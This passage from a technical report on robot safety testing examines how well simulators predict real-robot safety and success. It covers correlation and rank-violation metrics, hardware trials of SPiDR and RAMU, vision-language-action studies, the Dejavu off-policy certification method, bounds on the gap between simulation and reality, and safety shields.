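In a made-up example, four walking policies have a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

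| Policy | Cost in the second simulator | Cost on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 30 |
| C | 15 | 40 |
| D | 20 | 50 |

The simulator ranks the policies correctly, so a developer who picks the policy with the lowest simulated cost gets the safest one. But the simulator underestimates every cost by at least 15 steps. All four policies stay within the budget in simulation, but three exceed it on the robot.

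An accurate score doesn't guarantee the right pass-or-fail result either. If a fifth policy had a cost of 24 in simulation and 26 on the robot, the prediction would be off by only two steps, yet the policy would pass the test in simulation but exceed its budget on the robot.

### Correlation and ranking errors

Researchers usually measure the agreement between simulated and real results with the Pearson correlation coefficient, r. If x is a policy's simulated result, y is its real result, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies, then

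r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

The correlation coefficient is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relationship. For policies A to D, the real cost is always 10 plus twice the simulated cost, so the correlation is 1 even though three of the four policies are unsafe.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out two other weaknesses of r. It can be low even when the simulator ranks every policy correctly, if the relationship is curved, and it can vary a lot by chance when the policies perform similarly. They therefore add the mean maximum rank violation. Each policy's score is the largest difference in real performance between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, or 0 if there is none.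 The measure is the average of these scores.

The table gives invented success rates for three policies in two simulators.

| | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy E | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| Policy F | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Policy G | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Correlation, r | | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Each simulator ranks one pair of policies in the wrong order. Simulator X swaps F and G, whose real success rates differ by only 0.05, so its score is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03. Simulator Y swaps E and F, whose real success rates differ by 0.40, so its score is (0.40 + 0.40 + 0)/3, or about 0.27. A measure based only on rank order would rate the two simulators equally, although a developer relying on Y would reject by far the best policy.

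### Safety budgets on two real robots

As and colleagues tested safety budgets on hardware. They trained policies entirely in simulation, then ran each one five times on a remote-controlled race car and ten times on a Unitree Go1 quadruped. The car had to reach a fixed goal while avoiding obstacles, and a motion-capture system tracked its position. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk forwards, walk sideways and turn, and every policy received the same command sequences.

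Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in the training simulator but far exceeded it on both robots. Policies trained with SPiDR, which penalises movements whose outcomes differ between the simulated environments, met the budget on both. When the team repeated the Go1 experiment with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, domain randomisation again met the budget only in simulation.

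Reward did not reliably reveal this difference in safety. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality, so a developer who measured only reward would have had no reason to suspect that one was unsafe. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the domain-randomised policies drove faster and often overshot the goal.

A second simulator, which included tyre forces, correctly predicted that domain randomisation would exceed the budget on the real car and that SPiDR would stay within it. This supports testing in a simulator that includes physics missing from training. But the evidence covers only one robot and two methods, and the team adjusted SPiDR's penalty weight on the real robots, so its success there wasn't predicted purely from simulation. The team's six simulated test tasks did not include the Go1, so they provide no evidence on whether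 a second simulator would have predicted the Go1's costs.

The number of trials also limits what the hardware results can show. SPiDR's policies completed all their Go1 trials without a fall. If there were five policies with ten independent trials each, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6 per cent on the fall rate. This is good evidence that the policies do not fall often, as a badly transferred policy would, but it does not rule out a rate of one fall in 50 walks, which would still be hazardous.

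### When equal scores in simulation meant little

RAMU's results are a reason not to rely on simulated rankings. RAMU, which trains in one environment and gives extra weight to bad outcomes, performed about as well as SPiDR on the four simulated tasks from the Real-World RL Suite. On the Go1 robot, RAMU followed the commands in only 12 ± 4.8 per cent of trials and fell in the rest.

As and colleagues think the main reason is that RAMU trained only in the nominal environment, without domain randomisation. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by adding domain randomisation to RAMU. They also ran RAMU with its default settings but tuned SPiDR's penalty weight on the robot.

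The comparison isn't a direct test of a second simulator either. The suite's quadruped is a different robot from the Go1, and its task is to run rather than to follow changing commands. The simulated comparison measured reward and joint costs, while the striking result on the Go1 was the number of falls. RAMU might have failed just as badly in a second simulation of the Go1, and that simulation would then have predicted the result on the real robot.

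The simulated race car did separate the two methods, as only SPiDR stayed within budget. In this case, the test with missing physics predicted the hardware result better than four tests with shifted parameters, although that could be a coincidence.

### Strong correlations with the wrong scores

Most studies of the correlation between simulated and real results involve robot arms that work from camera images. These robots can also fail because the real world looks different from the simulator. In one experiment, As and colleagues trained a policy to swing up a pole using only small greyscale images, and it stayed within budget in their test environment. However, that environment changed the physics but not the lighting or the background.

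In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested changes in appearance on a much larger scale, with more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot. They used a vision-language-action model, a neural network that converts camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The model learned each of five tasks by imitating 100 simulated demonstrations.

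The team trained the model under ten settings. One had no randomisation, five each varied a single factor (background, lighting, clutter, camera position or table height), three each varied three factors, and one varied all five. The simulated test used held-out perturbations, such as new textures, new clutter and shifted cameras. The real test changed the tablecloth, lighting, clutter, objects and their positions, with 260 trials per setting for most tasks and 520 for the cup task.

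The table gives success rates for the model trained with all five factors. The last column gives the correlation between simulated and real success rates across the ten settings, calculated from the published rates.

| Task | Simulated test | Real robot | r over ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 54% | 49.7% | 0.995 |
| Put a cup on a coaster | 44% | 41.0% | 0.995 |
| Strike a block with a hammer | 49% | 11.5% | 0.96 |
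| Stack two bowls | 65% | 63.1% | 0.97 |
| Pick up two bottles | 52% | 23.8% | 0.94 |

These correlations are strong. Averaged over the five tasks, the ten training settings rank in the same order in simulation as on the real robot. In both, varying the table height or the camera position helped more than varying the background, lighting or clutter alone, so a developer who used the simulated test to decide what to randomise would have chosen correctly.

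The robot did worse in reality than in simulation in all 50 combinations of task and setting. For the hammer task, simulated and real success rates have a correlation of 0.96, but the simulated rate is more than four times the real one. The order of difficulty also differed, as the robot did better on the bottle task than on the cup task in simulation but much better on the cup task in reality. Across all 50 combinations, the correlation is only 0.80.

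The bell figures are less certain. For the three combinations of factors, the paper's detailed trial counts for the bell task are identical to those for the bottle task. They give success rates of 17 to 21 per cent, while the paper's summary gives 40 to 48 per cent. The detailed counts were probably copied from the bottle task by mistake. If they are correct, r for the bell task drops to 0.79 and the overall ranking is no longer perfect.

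An average over test conditions can also hide a complete failure. With irrelevant objects on the table, the real robot failed the hammer task in all 600 trials (60 under each setting), even when training had included clutter. Its average success still rose and fell with the simulated average because of its results in other conditions.

The error is hard to correct because its size can change as policies improve. Jin and colleagues also trained a version of the model with reinforcement learning in simulation. The table gives its average success over the five tasks.

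| Training | Simulated test | Real robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 18.4% | 5.6% | 12.8 points |
| With reinforcement learning | 53.4% | 33.4% | 20.0 points |
| With reinforcement learning and domain randomisation | 70.8% | 42.8% | 28.0 points |

The three versions of the model rank in the same order in simulation and on the real robot, but the gap between simulated and real success is larger for the third version than for the first. Subtracting the first version's gap from the third version's simulated score predicts 58 per cent success on the real robot, but the actual rate was 43 per cent. The gap may have grown because reinforcement learning taught the model to exploit errors in the simulator. Part of the growth was unavoidable, though, because the first version's simulated success rate was only 5.6 per cent and had little room to fall.

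### Small differences between policies

Simulation predicts real-robot results less reliably when policies have similar scores. In the bowls task, the model trained with varied lighting scored 43 per cent in simulation and the one trained with varied backgrounds scored 42. On the real robot, the one trained with varied backgrounds was clearly better, scoring 40.4 per cent against 31.5.

Jin and colleagues found something similar when they redrew the randomised factors at every simulation step instead of once per episode. For the bell task, redrawing the background added 8 points to simulated success and redrawing the camera position added 3. On the real robot, the gains were 3.5 points for the background and 8.4 for the camera position. With 260 trials per setting, the real-robot gains are too uncertain to prove that the order reversed, but the simulated results would have been little help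 to a developer choosing between the two changes.

In *LocoManiLab*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared three policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid, running 20 simulated and 10 real trials per policy and task. The tasks were opening a fridge, carrying a cup from a shelf to a desk, and handling boxes on a conveyor. Each cell below gives the simulated success rate, then the real one.

| Policy | Fridge | Cup | Conveyor | Average |
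|---|---|---|---|---|
| XR-1 | 100% / 80% | 85% / 70% | 45% / 60% | 76.7% / 70.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 55% / 50% | 80% / 60% | 25% / 50% | 53.3% / 53.3% |
| Fast-WAM | 45% / 40% | 85% / 50% | 20% / 50% | 50.0% / 46.7% |

The three policies have the same average ranking in simulation and reality, and Wang and colleagues take this as support for using simulation to compare policies. The evidence is weak, because two random rankings of three policies agree one time in six. The second- and third-place policies on the real robot were also close, with 16 and 14 successes out of 30. On the cup task, Fast-WAM did slightly better than GR00T N1.7 in simulation but worse in reality.

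The errors on individual tasks are larger than the errors in the averages. Simulation overestimated performance on the cup task and underestimated it on the conveyor task, and these errors partly cancel when averaged. Over the nine combinations of policy and task, the correlation (r) between simulated and real results is about 0.68.

Wang and colleagues also trained each type of model separately, on simulated demonstrations for the simulator and on real ones for the robot. Their comparison therefore shows whether a type of model that learns well from simulated demonstrations also learns well from real ones, but not whether testing a single trained policy in simulation can predict how it will behave on hardware.

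A ranking can also depend on how severe the test is. Wang and colleagues ran a larger comparison in simulation, testing twelve policies under three levels of visual change. XR-1 was slightly ahead of a policy called DM0.5 on simple tasks at the mildest level, with 90.0 per cent success against 89.3 per cent. At the strongest level, which added clutter, lens distortion and a different robot colour, DM0.5 led by 83.0 per cent to 70.5 per cent. To choose between them, a developer would need to know how different the robot's workplace will look.

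### How closely should the test resemble the real scene?

A test simulator can imitate one real scene closely or vary its appearance widely. Li and colleagues compared these approaches in SIMPLER, an early set of simulated tests for policies trained on real robots. To imitate the scene, they fitted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping to recorded movements, put photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects, and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm. For the other approach, they varied the scene's appearance widely and averaged the results.

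They used both approaches to predict the success of six policies on a Google robot that picked up cans, moved objects and used drawers. They also tried a common shortcut, measuring how accurately each policy reproduces the actions in recorded demonstrations.

| Method of prediction | r | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded demonstrations | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| Simulator with varied appearance | 0.778 | 0.143 |
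| Simulator with matched appearance | 0.924 | 0.056 |

Simulated scenes that matched the real one gave the best predictions. Varying the appearance was particularly misleading for the drawer tasks, where the correlation with real results was 0.486, compared with 0.942 for matched scenes. Some policies were very sensitive to unrealistic images, so scenes that the real robot would never see lowered their average scores. A test with many perturbations may therefore be a poor predictor of performance in a particular place, even if it is good at finding weaknesses.

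The choice of policies probably made the correlations higher. The six included one network at the start of its training and another that was 15 per cent of the way through. r can be high when a simulator's results distinguish trained policies from barely trained ones, even if they don't distinguish between two good candidates.

SIMPLER also predicted the effects of some visual changes. With new patterned table textures, two policies' average success rate fell by 25 percentage points in reality and 24 in simulation. With new plain colours, it fell by 4 points in reality and 2 in simulation. In another simulated test, a policy called Octo-Base was much more sensitive to the arm's texture than one called RT-1-X. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and found the same difference. This is stronger evidence than a correlation calculated afterwards, because they saw the weakness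 in simulation before anyone tested for it on the robot.

Even with good graphics, a simulator predicts real results less well if its arm moves incorrectly. When Li and colleagues replaced the arm's fitted stiffness and damping with less accurate values, the mean maximum rank violation for the can task rose from 0.031 to 0.070 with one set of values and 0.100 with another.

*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to more kinds of perturbation. The researchers fitted the friction and inertia of a simulated arm's joints to three recorded movements, then compared three vision-language-action models on seven tasks under five visual and behavioural perturbations. Across nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated runs, simulated scores correlated strongly with real ones, both overall and for each perturbation, and the two scores were close to equal.

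They report a p-value below 0.001, meaning that a correlation this strong would appear less than once in a thousand times if there were no relationship. This doesn't measure how accurate the predictions are, because with 800 independent pairs even an r of 0.12 would give a p-value that low. The simulator offers 15 perturbations, but the hardware comparison covered only five, so it doesn't show, for example, whether simulation correctly predicts the effect of rewording an instruction.

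The models tested in SIMPLER and REALM learned from real demonstrations, so they could not have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. A walking policy trained in one simulator and tested in another may have learned to exploit an error that both share. Its score in the second simulator could then be much too high, even if that simulator predicts other policies' success well.

Tabletop tasks may also depend less on accurate physics than walking does. Jin and colleagues trained some policies with gravity at about a two-hundredth of its normal strength and almost no friction. Restoring normal physics improved success on the real robot, but by less than better graphics did. The policies imitated demonstrations, and a hand can follow much the same path to a cup whatever the cup weighs. A quadruped trained in such conditions would probably fall as soon as it tried to walk under normal physics,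 so a good correlation between simulated and real results for an arm is weak evidence of one for a legged robot.

### Why success rates say little about rare accidents

A success rate does not distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones. Two robots that each fail to deliver a cup in 20 per cent of trials have the same success rate, even if one stops with the cup in its hand and the other drops it on someone's foot. The graded score in REALM has the same limitation. It divides the task of putting an object into a container into five equal stages (reaching, grasping, lifting, moving close and placing inside), so a robot that lifts a glass scores 0.6 whether it then stops or drops the glass and breaks it.

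The system that succeeds most often may not be the safest. Wang and colleagues tested policies in simulation with several whole-body controllers, which convert a policy's commands into balanced movement. For GR00T N1.7 on simple tasks, the controller with the highest success rate had more falls in its successful episodes than another controller. In one combination of policy, controller and task type, nearly 23 per cent of the successful episodes included a fall. A simulator that predicted success perfectly could therefore still lead a developer to choose the robot that falls more often.

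Most of these studies also had too few trials to detect rare accidents. Jin and colleagues ran 260 trials for most combinations of task and setting, but a robot that had no accidents in 260 trials could still have an accident rate of about 1 per cent. If no policy had an accident in simulation, researchers could not calculate r for accident rates, because the formula would divide by zero.

Pooling the trials would not solve the problem if rare accidents and common failures have different causes. A robot may often miss a cup because its policy misjudges distances, and the policy will make the same mistake in simulation. A rare accident may come from a worn gear or a sudden drop in battery voltage that the simulator doesn't model. The simulator's accuracy in predicting missed cups would then be no evidence that it predicts the accident rate accurately.

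Shi and colleagues found an attack in simulation that made the ANYmal quadruped fail, and it also worked on the real robot. Simulation can therefore predict a specific dangerous failure. But their experiment started from a failure found in simulation, so it doesn't show how many failures occur only on the real robot.

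## What evidence could justify deployment when the target may lie outside the range?

The most useful evidence is data from the target environment. Collecting it with an untested policy would be dangerous, but developers can estimate how a new policy would behave from recordings of an older one that is already safe there.

Simulated tests can't replace data from the real robot, because they include only the differences that someone built into them. If a real quadruped has a loose knee joint that nobody simulated, even 10,000 safe episodes in simulation provide little evidence about how it will walk. An hour of recordings from that robot includes the effects of the loose knee, even if nobody has noticed it.

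### Testing a new policy on an old policy's recordings

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, present a method called Dejavu. It is for a robot that already works under a safe policy, the incumbent, which its developers want to replace with a candidate trained in simulation. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the candidate in simulation, starting from the incumbent and penalising large differences from it. Then freeze it.
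2. Run the incumbent in the real environment and record every state, action and cost.
3. For each recorded action, divide the candidate's probability of choosing it by the incumbent's. Multiply these ratios together, from the start of the episode up to each step, to get that step's weight.
4. Multiply each step's cost by its weight, and add up the results over the episode.
5. Use these totals to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's expected cost.
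6. Deploy the candidate if the bound is within the budget. Otherwise, record more episodes, or reject the candidate once the allowance of recordings runs out.

Suppose a robot takes two steps, each either fast or slow. Fast steps are harmless in the simulator, but the real floor is more slippery than any in training, and each fast step there incurs a penalty of 1. The incumbent steps fast with probability 0.2 and the candidate with probability 0.4. The ratio is therefore 0.4/0.2 = 2 for a fast step and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for a slow one. The table shows 100 recordings of the incumbent in their expected proportions.

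| Steps | Recordings | Recorded cost | Weights | Reweighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 4 | 2 | 2 and 4 | 6 |
| Fast, slow | 16 | 1 | 2 and 1.5 | 2 |
| Slow, fast | 16 | 1 | 0.75 and 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Slow, slow | 64 | 0 | 0.75 and 0.56 | 0 |

The average recorded cost is 0.4 and the average reweighted cost is 0.8. The reweighted figure is correct for the candidate, which takes an average of 0.8 fast steps per episode. If the budget is 0.7, the candidate is unsafe. The developers can discover this without running it on the real floor, even though its simulated cost is 0.

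The calculation doesn't use the simulator, because the costs come from the real floor and the weights depend only on the two policies. A poor simulator may produce candidates that fail the test or need more recordings to pass, but it doesn't weaken the test.

Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. In this example, the reweighted costs have a standard deviation of 1.34, compared with 0.69 for the candidate's own costs. Reweighting therefore needs nearly four times as many episodes as running the candidate directly to give an equally precise estimate.

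### From an estimate to a decision

Dejavu uses a betting test like the one Snyder and colleagues use to compare policies. Its evidence score rises after an episode whose reweighted cost is below the budget and falls after one whose reweighted cost is above it. The candidate policy passes once the score reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted chance of passing an unsafe policy.

Developers who keep improving a robot will run many such tests, and each one is another chance to pass an unsafe policy. Dejavu divides a fixed total probability of error among an unlimited sequence of tests. Tangri and Calliess set this total at 7.5 per cent in their experiments and allowed another 2.5 per cent for the chance that the first incumbent was unsafe.

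By their formula, the first test gets about 1.9 per cent, so the score has to reach 53. The next test gets about 2.7 per cent if the candidate passes, but only about 0.9 per cent if it fails, which raises the required score to 107.

This leaves at most a 10 per cent chance that any policy in the sequence has an expected cost above the budget, which may be too high for a robot that works near people. The bound applies only to average cost, so a policy can pass the test and still have some very bad episodes.

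### How well did Dejavu work?

Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three simulated tasks, using a second version of each simulator as the target. In one task, a running robot had to stay below 3.21 metres per second. In another, a small robot had to reach a goal among 16 hazards. The third was a game in which the player had to cross a frozen lake on a four-by-four grid while avoiding icy tiles.

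They deliberately made the training simulators optimistic. In the target, the two robots' motors were 10 to 30 per cent stronger than in training, and the goal-seeking robot also carried out each command one step late. On the lake, the success setting for moves was 50 per cent in training but 30 to 40 per cent in the target.

Across 20 seeds per task, Dejavu met its safety guarantee on all three tasks. It also earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe, SPiDR and a 2015 off-policy safety test, which hardly improved on the starting policy. A fourth method, which learned directly in the target, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the budget.

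SPiDR's good safety record partly reflects tuning. For each target, Tangri and Calliess tried several values of SPiDR's penalty weight on three versions of that target. Among the values that produced the fewest unsafe deployments, they kept the one with the highest reward. Dejavu didn't need this tuning. Someone with only a real robot would have to risk unsafe trials to tune SPiDR this way.

But Dejavu needs much more data from the target. For the running task, it used an average of 9.6 million steps there, or about 53 hours of operation at 50 commands a second. SPiDR used none apart from the tuning trials. Dejavu's longer data collection may be acceptable if the incumbent does useful work in the meantime.

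The experiments don't confirm the 10 per cent limit very precisely, since a policy that succeeds on all 20 seeds could still have a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. They also didn't involve a physical robot.

### When the test can't help

Dejavu needs a safe incumbent policy, which a newly built robot doesn't have. For two of the tasks, Tangri and Calliess chose the starting policy by trying it in the most difficult corner of the target's parameter range, then checked it on recordings from the target. A real robot's developers wouldn't know where that corner was. They could start with a slow, hand-written controller, but a fast learned gait might be too different from that controller for Dejavu to test.

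The incumbent must also sometimes choose the actions that the candidate would choose. If the incumbent always sends a motor command of 10 newton metres and the candidate always sends 10.1, the recordings contain none of the candidate's actions. Every weight is then 0, and the costs can't be used to evaluate the candidate.

Adding randomness to the incumbent isn't enough if the candidate is deterministic. In the two-step example, a candidate that always stepped slowly would have an 80 per cent chance of matching the incumbent at each step, but only about a two in ten billion chance of matching it at all of 100 steps. With continuous motor commands, the probability of an exact match is zero even for a single step. Developers often remove a policy's random variation before deployment, but a certificate for the random version doesn't cover the deterministic one.

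A candidate that is random but very different from the incumbent is also hard to certify, because the ratios multiply across steps. Ten fast steps in a row would have a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a few rare recordings could determine the whole estimate. This is why step 1 penalises differences from the incumbent. A series of small changes may still lead to a very different policy, but only if every policy along the way is safe enough to pass.

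*SPoRt* (2025) also starts from a safe policy, but limits the ratio between a new policy's action probabilities and the safe policy's. If the new policy is at most 1 per cent more likely than the safe one to take any action, an accident can become up to 1.01¹⁰⁰ = 2.7 times as likely over 100 steps, and up to about 21,000 times as likely over 1,000 steps. The paper acknowledges that the bound it computes in advance can be very conservative.

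Dejavu caps every weight at about 2.7 to keep a few recordings from dominating. The guarantee assumes that no weight reaches the cap, because capping removes cost and makes the candidate look safer than it is. Tangri and Calliess found that 80 per cent of the average weight remained after capping for the running task, 92 per cent for the goal task and 98 per cent for the lake, so the assumption failed in all three.

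If every step of the running task lost 20 per cent of its weight, the hidden cost could be as high as 20, against a budget of 5. The real error was probably much smaller, because weights tend to deviate most late in an episode, when costs are heavily discounted. The policies stayed safe, but the theorem didn't guarantee that they would.

The test can also reject safe candidates. With the weights capped at 2.7, a single reweighted cost in the running task could in principle be as high as 272, and it takes many recordings to rule out a few such episodes. By the paper's lower bound on the data required, a candidate with a true cost between about 2.9 and the budget of 5 would need, on average, more than the 1,024 recordings allowed in the first test.

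Finally, the recorded episodes must be independent, and the robot's surroundings must not change. Recordings of the incumbent on dry floors in summer don't show how the candidate will walk on wet floors in winter. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many real systems run without resets and change over time. Their method allows the target to lie outside the training range, but only if conditions during deployment resemble those in the recordings.

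### Choosing which policy to test

Stored data can also help developers choose a candidate policy. Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, trained 60 policies for a robot arm to grasp a cube, using three seeds for each of 20 randomisation settings. Evaluating one policy on the real arm took 60 to 75 minutes, so they looked for a way to rank the policies without running them.

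Their score combines two measurements. One is the policy's performance in simulated environments held out from training. The other is how closely the policy network's internal activations on stored images from the real camera resemble those from training. The score is the product of the two measurements, each rescaled so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. It ranked the policies more accurately than either measurement alone and needed only dozens of real images.

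Developers who use domain randomisation hope that the real scene will resemble the training scenes, and the image measurement checks whether it does. But the measurement can miss physical differences, since wet tiles may look much like dry ones. The score is also relative, so one policy could get the top score even if all 60 policies were unsafe. The score can help developers choose which policy to put through a safety test, but it can't replace the test.

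### Measuring the simulator's error

Engineers can measure how wrong the simulator is and add errors of that size to their simulated tests, instead of testing one policy at a time. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this for a quadruped and the wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech. They modelled each robot as a simple vehicle that drives forward and turns.

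They gave each robot random commands from random positions and compared its movement over one step of the model with the prediction. The largest error they found became the bound. After N independent observations, the probability that this bound covers at least a share 1 − ε of all errors, under the same sampling, is at least

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

With 95 per cent confidence, the bound covers at least 99.5 per cent of errors for the wheeled robots, based on 600 observations, and at least 97 per cent for the quadruped, based on 100.

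The team then added a random disturbance, no larger than the bound, to every step of the simulation. They tried controllers until they found one for each robot that, again with 95 per cent confidence, would succeed on at least 99 per cent of random obstacle courses. On hardware, these controllers succeeded in all 40 runs with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the quadruped, without further tuning. This is encouraging, although the quadruped's ten successes are still compatible with a failure rate above 25 per cent.

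The bound covers most single steps, but a run has many chances to exceed it. If each step has a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, a 200-step run has a 63 per cent chance of exceeding the bound at least once. A small excess may do no harm, because the controller can correct it.

A consistent error is more worrying, because the simulated disturbances are random at each step and so partly cancel out. A worn leg might pull the robot left at every step by an amount well within the bound, and take it much further off course than the random disturbances did.

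The bound also depends on where the team measured it. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports different gaps in different environments, so a bound measured on a dry laboratory floor may be too small for a wet floor.

A single bound for every movement is also crude. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) instead uses a bound that depends on the robot's state and command, which allows a larger margin for movements that are harder to predict. But the paper measures the gap between a simple model and a more detailed simulator, so the result applies to a real robot only if the detailed simulator is accurate.

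Measuring the gap also requires a safe way to move the robot. Akella and colleagues sent speed commands to the quadruped through an existing walking controller. For a learned policy that commands each joint directly, engineers would also have to measure errors in the joints' movements and would need a safe controller to collect the data.

### Staged trials with a safety shield

At some point the new policy has to control the robot. A safety shield can make this less dangerous by handing control to a backup policy when the new policy proposes a risky action. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) combines a shield with a stage between simulation and deployment.

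The first stage trains a main policy to reach a goal and a backup policy to avoid obstacles. A safety network predicts how close the robot will come to an obstacle if it takes the proposed action and then does its best to avoid a collision. If the predicted distance is too small, the backup policy takes over, acting as a shield. The second stage, called Lab, refines the main policy in more realistic surroundings with the shield switched on. Compared with earlier methods that trained safety networks only on whether a collision occurred, this method reduced safety violations by up to 77 per cent in Lab training and up to 38 per cent in later tests.

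The Lab stage also provides a lower limit on the expected success rate in new environments. The method trains a whole distribution of policies and draws from it at random. The limit is

observed success − √((K + ln(2√N / δ)) / (2N)),

where N is the number of Lab environments, δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and K measures how far Lab training has changed the distribution of policies. Suppose the observed success rate is 95 per cent, K is 5 and δ is 0.01. With 100 Lab environments, the guaranteed rate is about 70 per cent, and with 1,000 it is about 87 per cent. The limits reported for *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* are between 70 and 90 per cent, which would still allow at least one failure in ten attempts.

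The guarantee assumes that the real environments come from the same distribution as the Lab environments. Hsu and colleagues used simulated rooms for the Lab stage, so their limits cover new simulated rooms but not errors in the simulator's physics. Their indoor trials with a real quadruped are separate evidence. The researchers suggest that companies with enough resources could use real test sites instead of simulated rooms, but the method needs at least a few hundred environments for a reasonably tight limit.

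The shield can also fail outside its own training conditions. If the safety network has learned stopping distances on dry floors, it may switch to the backup policy too late on a wet one. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026), a shield for a simulated hopping robot took over whenever the predicted chance of success fell below 99 per cent. Under the stronger of the disturbances tested, the shield produced 7.9 per cent more successes on average, but the success rate remained below 99 per cent. The paper attributes this to the main policy taking the robot into states unlike those in the shield's training data.

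Engineers could reduce this problem by fitting the shield to real recordings. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a learned model of the robot's movement to check whether the backup policy could return the robot to a known safe region within a set number of steps. The safety bound adds up the risk allowed at each step, so keeping the total below 1 per cent over 1,000 steps requires an average below 0.001 per cent per step. Verifying a risk that small would take a great deal of data.

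Before relying on a shield, developers should test the backup policy on the real robot. They could attach the robot to a safety line and trigger the backup at gradually higher speeds, first on dry floors and then on wet ones. If the backup policy proves safe and can do some useful work, it could also serve as the first incumbent for a test like Dejavu's, provided its actions are varied enough to overlap with the candidate's.
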